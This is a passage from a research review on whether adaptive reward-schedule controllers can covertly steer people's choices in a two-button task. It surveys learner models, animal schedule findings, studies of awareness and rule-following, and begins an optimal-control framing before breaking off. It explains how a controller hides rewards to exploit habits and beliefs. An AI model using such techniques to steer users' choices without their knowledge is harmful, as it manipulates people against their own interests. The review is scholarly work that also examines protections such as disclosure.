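Models that predict choices well can also have a more basic fault, which is that they respond incorrectly when the rewards change. Xie (2026) tested for this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. Xie trained several models on artificial choices generated from known rules, so that the models' responses could be compared with the correct ones. At test time, Xie kept each simulated participant's past choices but replaced the rewards with another participant's.

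In one task with four options, the rule that produced the choices relied almost entirely on rewards. A fine-tuned language model predicted the original choices nearly as well as the true rule did. Its average penalty per choice was 0.39, compared with 0.36 for the true rule, on the same logarithmic penalty that Dezfouli and colleagues used for training. After the swap, the true rule's penalty rose by 2.07 and the language model's by only 0.19, so the language model was barely using the rewards. It could predict well from past choices instead, because someone who has pressed one button ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever made them start.

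A simple reinforcement-learning model predicted the original choices worse, with a penalty of 0.56, but the changes in its probabilities were closer to the truth. In a second task, the language model did better on both measures, so the result doesn't favour simple models in general. Xie also used no human participants and no controller. The finding still matters for steering because a controller can change only the rewards. If a learner model mostly extrapolated from past choices, the controller would have little reason to prefer one order of rewards over another. Controller designers should therefore test how a model responds to altered rewards as well as how often it predicts the next press.

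### Better models since 2020

Learner models have improved a great deal since Dezfouli and colleagues built theirs. The broadest is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the choices of 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted choices in tasks it had not trained on, including one with three options, where the specialised model did much worse. Dezfouli and colleagues needed hundreds of people to play each game before training could begin, but a general model might supply simulated players to train a controller for a game that nobody has played yet.

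It is less certain whether Centaur responds to rewards as people do. Xie cites an earlier paper, written with Jian-Qiao Zhu, in which they argue that Centaur may have learned a shortcut instead of the psychology behind the tasks. Xie's own test used a different language model with the same Llama base as Centaur and a similar training procedure.

Other researchers have made the models smaller. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often predicted individual animals' and people's choices better than classical models did. Networks this small are easier to inspect, so a designer could see how a reward changes the learner's preference. But when trained on one subject alone, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the classical models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 trials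 for one group of mice by training a large network on many subjects and then using it to teach a small one. The same technique worked for people with 150 to 200 trials each. A session of the two-button task has only 100 trials, so it would end before a controller had a model of that person. The controller would have to start with a model of people in general, as the 2020 controller did, or use records from the same person's earlier sessions.

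*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, by Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, replaced parts of a classical learning model with neural networks, one part at a time. The 862 participants chose among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best classical model predicted 60.6% of new participants' choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A more flexible learning rule raised this only to 60.8%. Giving the model a memory of past rewards, separate from its running estimates of each option's payoff, raised it to 68.3%, as good as an unrestricted neural network.

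This suggests that people's choices depend on more of their history than Q-learning allows. In the fitted model, the effect of a reward depended strongly on earlier rewards, whose influence took up to several dozen trials to disappear. A controller that could use these effects could gain more from the order of rewards than one designed for a Q-learner. But the best models still failed to predict almost a third of the choices, and a controller can't reliably hide a reward from someone without predicting their next press.

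Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses Centaur, a very small network or one of these hybrid models to steer people with a reward schedule. The closest work, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues, uses very small networks only to analyse the choices of people under manipulation. The most recent published work in which a learner model steered people in the two-button task is the competition's results article, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. Its most successful model was the hand-built CATIE.

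The three-step method has spread, mainly at Google DeepMind and for cooperative purposes. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes training simulated players on human data, then training a program to divide money in ways that real players would vote for. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), the program recommended which players in a group should be connected. Cooperation ended at 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed connections.

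Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) came closest to steering people by reward in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. Four players repeatedly received money from a common pool and chose how much to put back, and the pool emptied if they kept too much. A program trained on simulated players decided how much each player received. With real people, it produced about 150% more total earnings than the best of three hand-designed rules, partly by cutting off players who gave nothing back and readmitting them soon after.

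Koster and colleagues credit this success to their simulated players, whose results closely matched those of real groups, even under the program's own unfamiliar policy. Model error evidently didn't hinder the program much. One reason may be that the training data came from several hundred games under many different allocation rules and so covered a wide range of situations. Another is that the program controlled real incentives. People who gave nothing back could lose their income, and a model can predict that many will respond to that threat without capturing the fine detail of human learning. Under the equal-reward constraint, a controller can use only that fine detail. Koster and colleagues also retrained their program on the data from their first experiments and tested it again, much as Dezfouli and colleagues had proposed.

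It is hard to say how much a better learner model would improve steering in the two-button task. If people had behaved exactly like the 2020 network, the controller would have reached 76.4% instead of 70%, but a more accurate model might show that people are harder to steer than that network was. Researchers could test this directly by training one controller on the old network and another on a newer model, then randomly assigning new participants to one or the other. At 2020 pay rates, testing each controller on 150 people would cost about $200 in total.

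## Do people respond to reward schedules as animals do?

Psychologists spent decades measuring how reward schedules affect rats and pigeons. If people respond in the same way, a controller that places rewards could use those results instead of collecting new data for every task. The findings carry over to people only partly, and best when people are too busy to think about the rewards.

Most of the animal experiments offer a single lever or key and measure how fast the animal responds and how long it continues after the rewards stop. The two-button task instead measures which option a person chooses. A schedule could strongly affect pace and persistence but have little effect on choice.

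### The four basic schedules

In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner catalogued how animals behave under different reward schedules, and four of these became standard. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a number of responses. An interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed. The number of responses or the length of time can be fixed, or it can vary unpredictably around an average.

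| Schedule | What earns a reward | Typical pattern in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses, such as 20 | A pause after each reward, then a fast run to the next |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | Fast, steady responding |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A pause after each reward, then faster responding as the next one comes due |
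| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average | Steady responding at a moderate pace |

In names like "fixed-ratio", "fixed" means that the requirement stays the same throughout. A fixed-ratio schedule is still adaptive in the sense used for the competition's two tracks, because it counts the animal's responses.

In *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, Baum (2025) gives hunting and gambling as everyday examples of variable-ratio schedules, because more time spent brings more rewards at unpredictable moments. Waiting for an expected email is closer to a variable-interval schedule, since a person can only check now and then.

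Animals respond much faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, but they stop if the ratio gets too high, which researchers call ratio strain. In the pigeon experiments that Baum reviews, variable-ratio schedules kept the birds pecking only while they earned at least about 0.4 food deliveries a minute. Variable-interval schedules kept them pecking even when food came far less often.

RaCaS, the competition's winning program, used something close to a fixed ratio on the target button. An animal on such a schedule tends to do something else just after each reward. A person in the two-button task has to press one of the buttons, so the nearest equivalent is pressing the non-target button, which RaCaS discouraged.

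### Why do ratio schedules produce faster responding?

Baum's explanation starts from how much extra reward an animal gets for responding faster. If B is the number of responses per minute and R the number of rewards per minute, the two kinds of variable schedule give, in the simplest case:

Ratio: R = B / N

Interval: R = 1 / (T + 1/B)

Suppose a ratio schedule requires an average of 30 responses per reward (N = 30), and an interval schedule has an average wait of half a minute before the next reward becomes available (T = 0.5). An animal that responds 60 times a minute gets almost the same number of rewards on both, 2 a minute on the ratio schedule and 1.94 on the interval schedule. If it doubles its pace to 120, it gets 4 rewards a minute on the ratio schedule but only 1.97 on the interval schedule. If it slows to 6 responses a minute, it still gets 1.5 rewards a minute on the interval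 schedule, but only 0.2 on the ratio schedule.

In Baum's model, food prompts pecking and pecking brings food. When a ratio schedule requires few pecks per food delivery, the bird pecks faster and faster until it reaches a physical limit or other activities compete for its time. When the schedule requires very many, slower pecking brings less food, which slows the pecking further until it stops. The model therefore explains ratio strain well, which is the breakdown of responding at high ratios. In the simulations, a ratio of 320 pecks per food delivery sustained some pecking and a ratio of 640 sustained none. On an interval schedule, the pecking rate settles at a stable intermediate level.

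The model explains the difference in pace less well. Baum set the maximum response rate at 200 for ratio schedules and 100 for interval schedules, on the grounds that pigeons on ratio schedules flick or nibble at the key instead of pecking it, so each recorded response takes less time. Other researchers have described this flicking, and a schedule where every extra response counts toward a reward would favour it. But the size of the difference comes from the maximum rates Baum chose, so the model doesn't predict it.

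A rival account concerns the pauses between responses. On an interval schedule, the longer an animal waits, the more likely it is that a reward has become available, so rewards tend to follow long pauses and the animal learns to respond slowly. Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, tested this with 36 rats. They used a special schedule that kept rewards coming at a set rate over time, as an interval schedule does, but didn't favour long pauses. It set the chance of reward for the next press from the rat's average pace over its last 50 pauses:

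chance of reward = t / (T × 50)

Here t is the total length of those 50 pauses, and T is the intended time between rewards. Suppose T is 30 seconds and the rat usually presses every 2 seconds. The chance of a reward is then 100 / (50 × 30), or 6.7%. If one pause lasts 10 seconds, the chance rises only to 7.2%. On an ordinary interval schedule that has a 1-in-30 chance of making a reward available each second, the same pause would raise the chance from 6.6% to about 29%.

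Rats on the special schedule pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule with a similar rate of reward. A third group, on an ordinary interval schedule with a similar rate of reward, pressed more slowly than both. Removing the advantage of long pauses therefore seems to have prevented the slower pressing.

This is hard to reconcile with Baum's account, because pressing faster on the special schedule brought no more food in the long run. But each group had only 12 rats, and an earlier experiment, in which rats pulled a chain, found faster responding on the ratio schedule even when the effect of long pauses was removed. Baum also objects that the pause account doesn't explain why animals respond so fast on ratio schedules, and that it predicts much slower responding on interval schedules than animals show. Each account is probably partly right.

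Whichever is right, the experiment clearly shows that feedback alone can influence animals. The rats earned rewards at similar rates, but the rule for which responses earned a reward changed how fast they worked.

### Why does behaviour last longer after occasional rewards?

When rewards stop, animals that were rewarded for only some of their responses keep responding longer than animals that were rewarded for every response. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* describes it as occurring in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

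*Affective–associative two-process theory* summarises one explanation, that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that have failed to arrive. After eight unrewarded presses, an animal used to a reward on every press has missed eight rewards, while an animal used to a reward on one press in four has missed only two, which it might attribute to chance.

*Avian Emotions* gives another explanation for cases where trials follow one another closely. The animal still remembers the last outcome when it responds again. An animal that has had only occasional rewards has often responded just after getting nothing and then earned a reward, so a run of unrewarded trials is familiar to it. An animal that has always earned a reward has never learned to respond in that situation.

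Frustration may also contribute. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) describes frustration at a missing reward as useful because it prompts an animal to give up on a failing behaviour and look elsewhere. In an older theory, the psychologist Abram Amsel proposed that animals trained with occasional rewards learn to carry on through frustration because doing so has led to rewards before.

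Simple Q-learning predicts the opposite effect, that a learner rewarded less often stops pressing sooner once rewards end. With a learning rate of 0.5, the learner's estimate of the option's value is close to 1 if every press has earned a reward. If only every fourth press has earned one, the estimate is about 0.53 just after a reward. Once rewards stop, each press halves the estimate, so it falls below 0.1 after four presses in the first case and three in the second. A controller that relied on this model would underestimate how long it could leave the target button unrewarded.

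The drawback of occasional rewards for the controller is that animals learn more slowly from them, as *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* notes. The natural solution is to reward often at first and then less and less. Both RaCaS and the neural-network controller trained by Dezfouli and colleagues did this.

Most tests of the effect have used animals, according to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*. Even for gambling, where the effect seems most relevant, *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a description of the human evidence as sparse. If people do show the effect, their preference for the target button should fade more slowly after a session than Q-learning implies, because only one in every few presses of the target was rewarded.

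### What changes when people can think about the task

People in schedule experiments have often not behaved like pigeons, possibly because they work out rules about the rewards and follow those rules. Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, tested whether people would show the animal patterns if a second task kept their minds busy.

In the first experiment, 40 students at Swansea University pressed a space bar for points. Each press lost them one point and each reward added 60, and the person with the best score would win a £50 token. Everyone spent ten minutes on each of three ratio schedules, presented in random order, which gave an average of one reward per 10, 30 or 60 presses. Half the students also had to count backwards aloud in sevens from a five-digit number. Reed analysed the last five minutes on each schedule.

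Students who only pressed the bar slowed down steadily as the ratio increased. Those who were counting pressed fastest at the middle ratio and more slowly at 10 and 60, a pattern that also occurs in animals. The difference between the two patterns was significant (p < .001).

The points help explain why the undistracted students slowed down. After the deduction for pressing, each press earned an average of 5 points at a ratio of 10, 1 point at a ratio of 30, and nothing at a ratio of 60. These students reasonably pressed less when each press earned less, although someone trying to get the highest score would have pressed as fast as possible on the first two schedules and not at all on the third. The counting students pressed faster at 30 than at 10, even though each press earned them a fifth as much.

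The second experiment used interval schedules, with 36 participants and average waits of 30, 60 and 120 seconds. Participants who were counting pressed more slowly as the waits grew longer, as animals do, while the others showed no consistent change. In the third experiment, 40 participants alternated between a ratio schedule and an interval schedule that copied its timing, so rewards came at nearly the same rate on both. The counting group pressed faster on the ratio schedule, but the other group pressed at about the same speed on both.

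That last result is the human counterpart of the rat experiment. At the same rate of reward, the rule for placing rewards changed how fast people worked, but only when they had something else to think about.

Reed suggests that people respond in two ways. One is fairly automatic and resembles what animals do. The other is deliberate, follows the relation between effort and reward, and takes over when people have attention to spare. To look for the two processes, Reed separated the presses that start a burst of activity from those that continue it. Counting backwards mostly affected the presses within a burst, while starting a burst seemed more automatic. This part of the evidence is weaker because the pattern was clear only in the first experiment, and the equation used to separate the two kinds of press accounted for less than half of the variation in most conditions.

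The experiments also can't show why counting had its effect. Counting aloud makes it harder to talk oneself through a rule, but it also takes attention that a person might need to track rewards over several minutes. Reed excluded volunteers with high scores for depression or unusual experiences, because earlier studies had found atypical responses to schedules in such people. Each group had only 18 to 20 people, so the pattern across all three experiments is more convincing than any single result.

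### Can a program shape what people do?

The schedules above reward something the learner already does. A trainer who wants a new behaviour can use shaping, rewarding rough approximations at first and then only closer and closer ones. Shaping lets a controller produce actions that a person might never have tried, as well as shift choices between existing options.

Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, tested how quickly a program should tighten its requirements. They asked 54 students to find an invisible circle on a blank screen by clicking. The target had a radius of 100 pixels, but at first any click within 400 pixels of its centre produced a pleasant tone, and other clicks produced an unpleasant one. The rewarded area shrank with each reward and matched the target after ten rewards.

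The program shrank the area in three ways, and each student did 15 rounds with each. After three rewards, the radius was about 213 pixels if most of the shrinking came early, 310 if it was steady, and 377 if most of it came late. A round ended after ten clicks in a row on the target, or after 50 clicks in total. Students needed an average of 23.4 clicks with early shrinking, 25.5 with steady shrinking and 27.3 with late shrinking.

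Tightening the requirement quickly worked best, as an earlier computer simulation by members of the team had predicted. Tightening quickly can make people stop earning rewards and lose the guidance those rewards gave them, but the task was apparently easy enough that this didn't matter much. It could matter more with a harder behaviour such as giving up smoking, which the researchers have in mind as an application.

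The experiment had no group without shaping, so it shows which way of tightening works best but not how much shaping helps. The students also knew they were looking for a target and wanted to find it, so the tones worked much like "warmer" and "colder" in a children's game. It would be harder for a controller to get people to do something they had no reason to do, and this study doesn't test that.

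### Does choice follow rewards in people too?

The controller in the two-button task needs to influence choice between options. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed the simplest rule for such choices, the matching law. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* states that under this law, an option's share of responses equals the share of rewards it has produced. An option that produces three-quarters of the rewards should therefore get 75% of the responses. Animals often deviate from this, so researchers now use the generalized matching equation introduced earlier. With the typical animal sensitivity of a = 0.8, that equation predicts about 71% instead.

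For RaCaS, the equation predicts that about 70% of presses would be on the target, and the actual figure was 69.8%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured the imbalance in the rewards people found by subtracting the other button's rewards from the target's and dividing by the total. The average was 0.49, so about 74.5% of the rewards came from the target, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. Raising 2.9 to the power 0.8 gives about 2.35 presses on the target for each press on the other button, or 70% of presses.

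But the calculation is partly circular, because people find more rewards on a button they press more. Suppose someone presses left 70 times in 100 purely out of habit, and each button gives a reward on a quarter of presses. That person gets an average of 17.5 rewards on the left and 7.5 on the right, from which the equation predicts that 66% of presses will be on the left. This is close to the actual 70%, even though the rewards had no influence on the person's choices.

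The payoff per press is a better measure of what the controller did. Under RaCaS, about 27% of presses on the target earned a reward, compared with 21% on the other button. So the controller made a press on the target about a quarter more likely to earn a reward, and much of the 2.9-to-1 imbalance came from people's own choices.

There is also little reason to expect the animal value of a to apply here, because uncollected rewards don't remain available in the two-button task. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* points out that researchers find matching consistently only when both options run on variable-interval schedules and rewards remain available until the learner collects them. Under those conditions, it makes sense to visit the poorer option now and then, since a reward has probably become available there.

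People's sensitivity to rewards varies a lot, even in tasks meant to measure it. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports approximate matching in species from fruit flies to humans. But in *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia*, healthy volunteers who chose between two card decks with changing payoffs had a sensitivity of only 0.37. With that value, the rewards found under RaCaS would predict a target share of 60%.

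*Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, a reanalysis of 311 data sets from 25 studies, confirmed that people's choices often depart from what the programmed rewards predict. It attributed much of the difference from animals to the studies' methods, not to a basic difference between species. A later paper, *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, supports this, reporting that people's choices come closer to the equation when rewards are more frequent or when the experimenter gives signals that help people tell the options apart.

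A controller can therefore rely on schedules to affect people's pace, at least when their attention is elsewhere. Schedules probably affect persistence too, though the evidence for that comes mostly from animals. Their effect on choice is less predictable, because the same imbalance in rewards can produce a strong preference in one task and a weak one in another. People can be influenced even when they are free to think about the task. Participants in the two-button task had no counting to distract them, and RaCaS still shifted their choices toward the target.

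## Does the influence survive being noticed?

A person in the two-button task could notice three things. They could notice the link between a choice and its reward, for instance that the left button seems to give rewards more often than the right. They could notice a pattern, such as a reward on every fourth press of the left button. Or they could notice that someone is arranging the rewards to keep them on the left. A person can see the link or the pattern clearly without suspecting that anyone arranged the rewards.

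Most studies of awareness measure only whether people notice the link between their choices and the rewards, but the answer still helps predict whether a warning would weaken a controller's influence. If rewards can change choices without people noticing the link, a warning may do little, because there is no conscious belief to correct. If people have to notice the link first, the controller influences them through their beliefs about the buttons, and better information could undo the effect.

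### Were people learning or cooperating?

In 1955 the psychologist Joel Greenspoon reported an experiment in which participants said whatever words came to mind, one at a time, and the experimenter murmured an approving "mm-hmm" after each plural noun. They said more plural nouns than people who heard no murmur, yet few could say what had prompted the murmur. Many psychologists took this as evidence that rewards strengthen human behaviour automatically, as food strengthens a rat's lever-pressing.

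Others had trouble getting the same result. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* describes an introductory laboratory class in which students tried to get it using a smile, "Mmmm" or "Good" as the reward. A few students succeeded with some of their subjects, but most failed with all of theirs.

Don Dulany thought that participants' guesses about the murmur explained the effect. Dixon (1966), in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, recounts how Dulany compared people by their hypotheses. Some believed that the murmur meant they should carry on naming the same sort of thing. They were wrong, but their guess still led them to the right responses, since someone who follows "diamonds" with "rubies" and "pearls" keeps saying plural nouns. Such people couldn't state the experimenter's rule, so an interviewer would count them as unaware,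 although they were consciously following a rule of their own.

By 1974 William Brewer had reviewed the research on conditioning in adults and found no convincing evidence that it happens without awareness. Defenders of automatic conditioning replied that the experiments led people to look for a rule, so it was unsurprising that those who changed their behaviour had also found one.

Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970), in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, took the more direct approach of telling some people in advance. Each of 80 students met a stranger outside the laboratory who was secretly working with the researchers. The stranger told half of them that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "We" and was probably worried about getting the right results. All the students then made up 100 sentences. The experimenter, who didn't know which students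 had heard this, said "Good" after each sentence with "I" or "We" between the 21st and 70th sentences, and gave no praise before or after.

In the first 20 sentences, before any praise, the informed students already used the two pronouns about one and a half times more per ten sentences than the others did. Once the praise began, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. When the researchers adjusted for the informed students' head start, they also found that the two groups improved at similar rates.

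Richman and colleagues concluded that these learning curves probably reflect people's willingness to help more than any automatic effect of reward. That seems right for the early sentences, but it doesn't fully explain the end of the session, when the praise stopped and the informed students also used "I" and "We" less. Students who were only trying to help had no obvious reason to change, unless they took the silence to mean that the experimenter now wanted something else. Either way, the feedback influenced people who knew what it was for.

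The experiment also casts doubt on the interviews that researchers used to measure awareness. Afterwards, an interviewer classified 72.5% of the informed students and 65% of the others as aware of the link. More than a quarter of the informed students therefore failed to report a link they had been told about. Richman and colleagues suggest that the 30 unpraised sentences at the end may have affected their memory or motivation. A simpler possibility is that these students were following the stranger's advice not to say they had been told.

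Richman and colleagues were trying to improve on an earlier experiment by Leon Levy, which compared 16 informed and 16 uninformed people. The informed group used the praised words more during the praise phase. So telling people what the experimenter wanted did not make them do less of it in either experiment.

Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, found something similar without rewards. Participants saw nonsense syllables while hearing words, then rated the syllables. The ratings changed as conditioning theory predicted, but were related more closely to whether people had recognised the purpose of the experiment than to whether they had noticed which syllables went with which words. Most participants who recognised the purpose chose to cooperate.

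A student in the verbal experiments who says "We went home" instead of "They went home" gives up no money and may please a worried researcher. In the two-button task, people want to earn as much as they can, and the controller's goal doesn't help them do that. The verbal experiments show that knowing the purpose doesn't always end the influence, but they can't show how people would react to a controller whose purpose conflicts with their own.

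### Can rewards teach people about things they can't see?

Later researchers hid the relevant information instead of relying on interviews. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) flashed abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds between masking images, so that participants could not see them. The participants then chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or paid nothing depending on the hidden symbol. They could see the money they won or lost.

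The 20 participants ended up responding correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and won an average of £7.50. When they had to say whether two masked symbols were the same or different, they were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. This suggested that people could learn from a reward without seeing what predicted it. However, the researchers had excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. Even a partial glimpse evidently helped a lot, so the conclusion depends heavily on the remaining 20 having had none.

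*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) also found learning from hidden cues, but only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Most later attempts failed. In *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (2018), Reber, Samimizad and Mormann tested 29 people at four levels of visibility. They gave people more trials and larger payments when the images were harder to see, so that boredom would not explain a failure to learn. They found no evidence of learning once they had excluded any contribution from conscious perception.

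*Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments testing for unconscious learning. The first followed the 2008 design with more sensitive measures. The second hid the symbols differently, shortened the delay before the outcome, and replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself. Both produced evidence against unconscious learning, which is a stronger result than failing to find it.

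The same group then tested whether learning might show in the body before it showed in choices. The heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) found this difference only on trials where people had seen the symbol. The choices of the 27 people in the main analysis fitted the hypothesis of no learning nearly four times better than the hypothesis of learning.

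Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) found the starkest contrast in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. They measured learning by d′, a score of how well people's responses distinguish winning symbols from losing ones, where zero means not at all. People scored 2.90 when the symbols were in plain view and 0.03 when they were masked. Symbols that people had already learned in plain view also stopped guiding their responses once masked. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) found that hidden cues also failed to trigger trained habits.

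Several of these failures come from overlapping teams, but Reber's group was separate and reached the same conclusion. A better objection is that a mask removes information as well as awareness. If the brain barely registers a symbol, it may have too little to learn from, so a failure to learn is weak evidence about the role of awareness. The strict checks may also have excluded some of the trials on which unconscious learning was most likely.

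The closest meta-analysis is about fear rather than reward. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* covered 41 studies and found methodological problems in most of them. Some positive results remain for simpler kinds of learning. In *Unconscious Conditioning*, Greenwald and De Houwer followed unpronounceable letter strings with words from one of two categories. People became more accurate at rapidly sorting the words, even when most couldn't see the strings. But when the strings were clearly visible, only people who had noticed the connection between strings and categories showed the effect.

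Hidden rewards can also affect how hard people work at a task they already know, where they don't have to discover which action is rewarded. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. In another experiment, people squeezed a handle harder after an unseen image of a larger sum of money.

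The two-button task is much closer to the visible versions of these experiments. People see both buttons, know which one they pressed, and see whether it paid. They probably press the target because they come to believe it is the better button. If so, the controller's influence depends mostly on a conscious but mistaken belief. Some of the influence may still be automatic, particularly when people are distracted, as Reed's experiments with counting suggest.

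### When people follow a rule instead of the rewards

Adults often turn their beliefs about rewards into a rule and then follow it. Behaviour analysts distinguish contingency-shaped behaviour, which responds directly to its consequences, from rule-governed behaviour, which responds to a verbal statement from someone else or from the person's own thinking (Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues, 2020, *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire*). Children who can't yet talk respond to reward schedules much as animals do, but adults often don't. Adults who have received instructions tend to be slower to adjust when the rewards change, which researchers call insensitivity to contingencies.

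Charles Catania, Byron Matthews and Eliot Shimoff showed how strong such rules can be. Their participants pressed buttons for points and, between rounds, wrote down guesses about the best way to earn them. The experimenters also gave points for the guesses, gradually steering them toward statements such as "press slowly". People's pressing then tended to follow their guesses, even when the schedule of points for pressing would normally have produced the opposite pace.

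Mark Galizio found a limit to this when he gave people false instructions about how to avoid losing money. They kept following the instructions while doing so cost them nothing, but stopped once they had experienced losses from following them.

Ruiz and colleagues describe Robert Zettle and Steven Hayes's proposal that people follow rules for two reasons. In pliance, people follow a rule because others have rewarded them for doing as they were told. In tracking, they follow it because rules of that kind have described the world correctly. Someone who is tracking should drop a rule sooner when it stops working, because they cared about the results.

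Lyons and Zettle (2025), in *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility*, tested whether a hint could help people respond to a schedule for gaining and losing points. For 20 minutes, 105 students clicked a button. About one click in ten cost a point, and a click earned five points only if at least 15 seconds had passed since the last one. Starting from 200 points, a student who clicked once a second would end with about 80, while one who clicked every 15 seconds would end with nearly 600.

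Before starting, a third of the students heard a story about a houseplant harmed by too much watering. Its message, that doing less can achieve more, was useful for the task. The other students heard passages without this message. On average, the story made no difference. It seemed to help students who scored high on a questionnaire about tracking, while students who scored low on both tracking and pliance did worst after hearing it.

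This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from small groups within a sample of 105 people. A third of the students who heard the plant story couldn't identify its message afterwards, so the experiment is also a poor test of what a clear warning would do. The experiment does show that accurate but indirect advice about a schedule can easily have no effect.

Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, gave eight students two rules, such as "When the circle is red, press the left chest" and a matching rule for blue and the right chest. Following one rule could earn a point about every 10 seconds, and following the other about every 60 seconds. When both colours appeared together and the students could not follow both rules at once, they favoured the one that had earned points more often.

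A second experiment left out the instructions, and people still came to prefer the colour that was rewarded more. The rewards in the first experiment may therefore have strengthened a preference for a colour rather than a rule. That experiment had eight people, and following one rule was rewarded six times as often as following the other, so it provides little evidence about what a controller could do under the equal-reward constraint. It does suggest that past rewards can influence which of two instructions a person obeys.

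### A rule can protect people or trap them

Someone who decides to alternate between the buttons regardless of feedback will have a target share of 50% under any schedule, but they may earn nothing. An adaptive controller that detected the alternation could put every left reward on a trial when the person presses right, and every right reward on a trial when they press left. Pressing only one button guarantees 25 rewards, but if that button happens to be the target, the target share will be 100%.

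A rule that people infer from the rewards can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone under RaCaS concludes that the left button gives a reward on every fourth press. The rule is accurate for a while, and it gives them a reason to keep going through three unrewarded presses. If they try the right button, the pattern on the left stops, which seems to confirm that leaving was a mistake. Galizio's participants gave up a false rule when they experienced the losses it caused, but under RaCaS most of the loss is rewards on the right button that the person never sees.

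Noticing the pattern could therefore increase the controller's influence, but there is little evidence that it does. The colleagues who said they had worked out the logic were trying early fixed schedules, not RaCaS, and *Behind RaCaS* doesn't report how many of them said so or how often they pressed the target. Under a fixed schedule, spotting the pattern might have helped them collect more rewards from both buttons.

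### What would happen if people knew about the controller?

No experiment found so far on steering people by reward schedule tells participants about the controller, though one may exist in the wider research on bandit tasks. This is a serious gap, because disclosure is one of the easiest protections to offer. The designers of RaCaS tried their early schedules on themselves, knowing what the schedules were for, but they published no figures for their own choices.

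The effect would probably depend on what people learned. Knowing that the controller favours left gives a person no financial reason to avoid left, since pressing only right earns the same 25 rewards as pressing only left. Some people might be irritated and press right, and others might go along with the controller, as most of Page's participants did with the experimenter.

Knowing that each button carries exactly 25 rewards would be more useful. Suppose that after 70 trials someone has found 18 rewards on the left and 3 on the right. The left button can have at most 7 rewards remaining for the last 30 trials, while the right could have as many as 22. The person can't tell how many of the right button's rewards they have already missed, but a few presses there are worth trying. Under RaCaS those presses would often be rewarded, because the program saves for the end any rewards it couldn't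 hide. A controller designed for informed people would presumably hide those rewards earlier.

An experiment could give one group the usual instructions, tell a second about the equal totals, and tell a third that a program is trying to draw them to a particular button. Each group would need a comparison in which the rewards fall at random, because a warning may change people's choices even when nobody is steering them. If warned people chose the target on 55% of trials under RaCaS but on only 40% when the rewards were random, the schedule would still be shifting their choices by 15 percentage points. Without that comparison, the 55% would make it seem that the warning had removed most of the influence.

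## How far could a learner be steered in theory?

Experiments on people show how much influence particular controllers had, but not how much was possible. The maximum can be calculated for a simulated learner if the controller knows its exact rule. In the two-button task, this maximum ranges from 63% for one simple learner to nearly 100% for another. A learner that is good at earning rewards isn't necessarily harder to steer.

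### Steering as a control problem

Engineers use the mathematics of optimal control to choose a series of inputs that will bring a system to a goal, such as the engine burns that land a rocket using the least fuel. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* treats a learning algorithm as the system and the rewards as the inputs. The two-button task fits this description well.

| Part of the control problem | In the two-button task |
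|---|---|
| State | What the learner remembers, plus the trials and rewards left |
| Control | The controller's move: reward both buttons, only the left, only the right, or neither |
| Dynamics | The learning rule, which updates the learner's memory after each press |
| Payoff | One point for each press of the target |

Suppose x is the current state and x′ is the state on the next trial. The largest number of target presses the controller can expect from now on is

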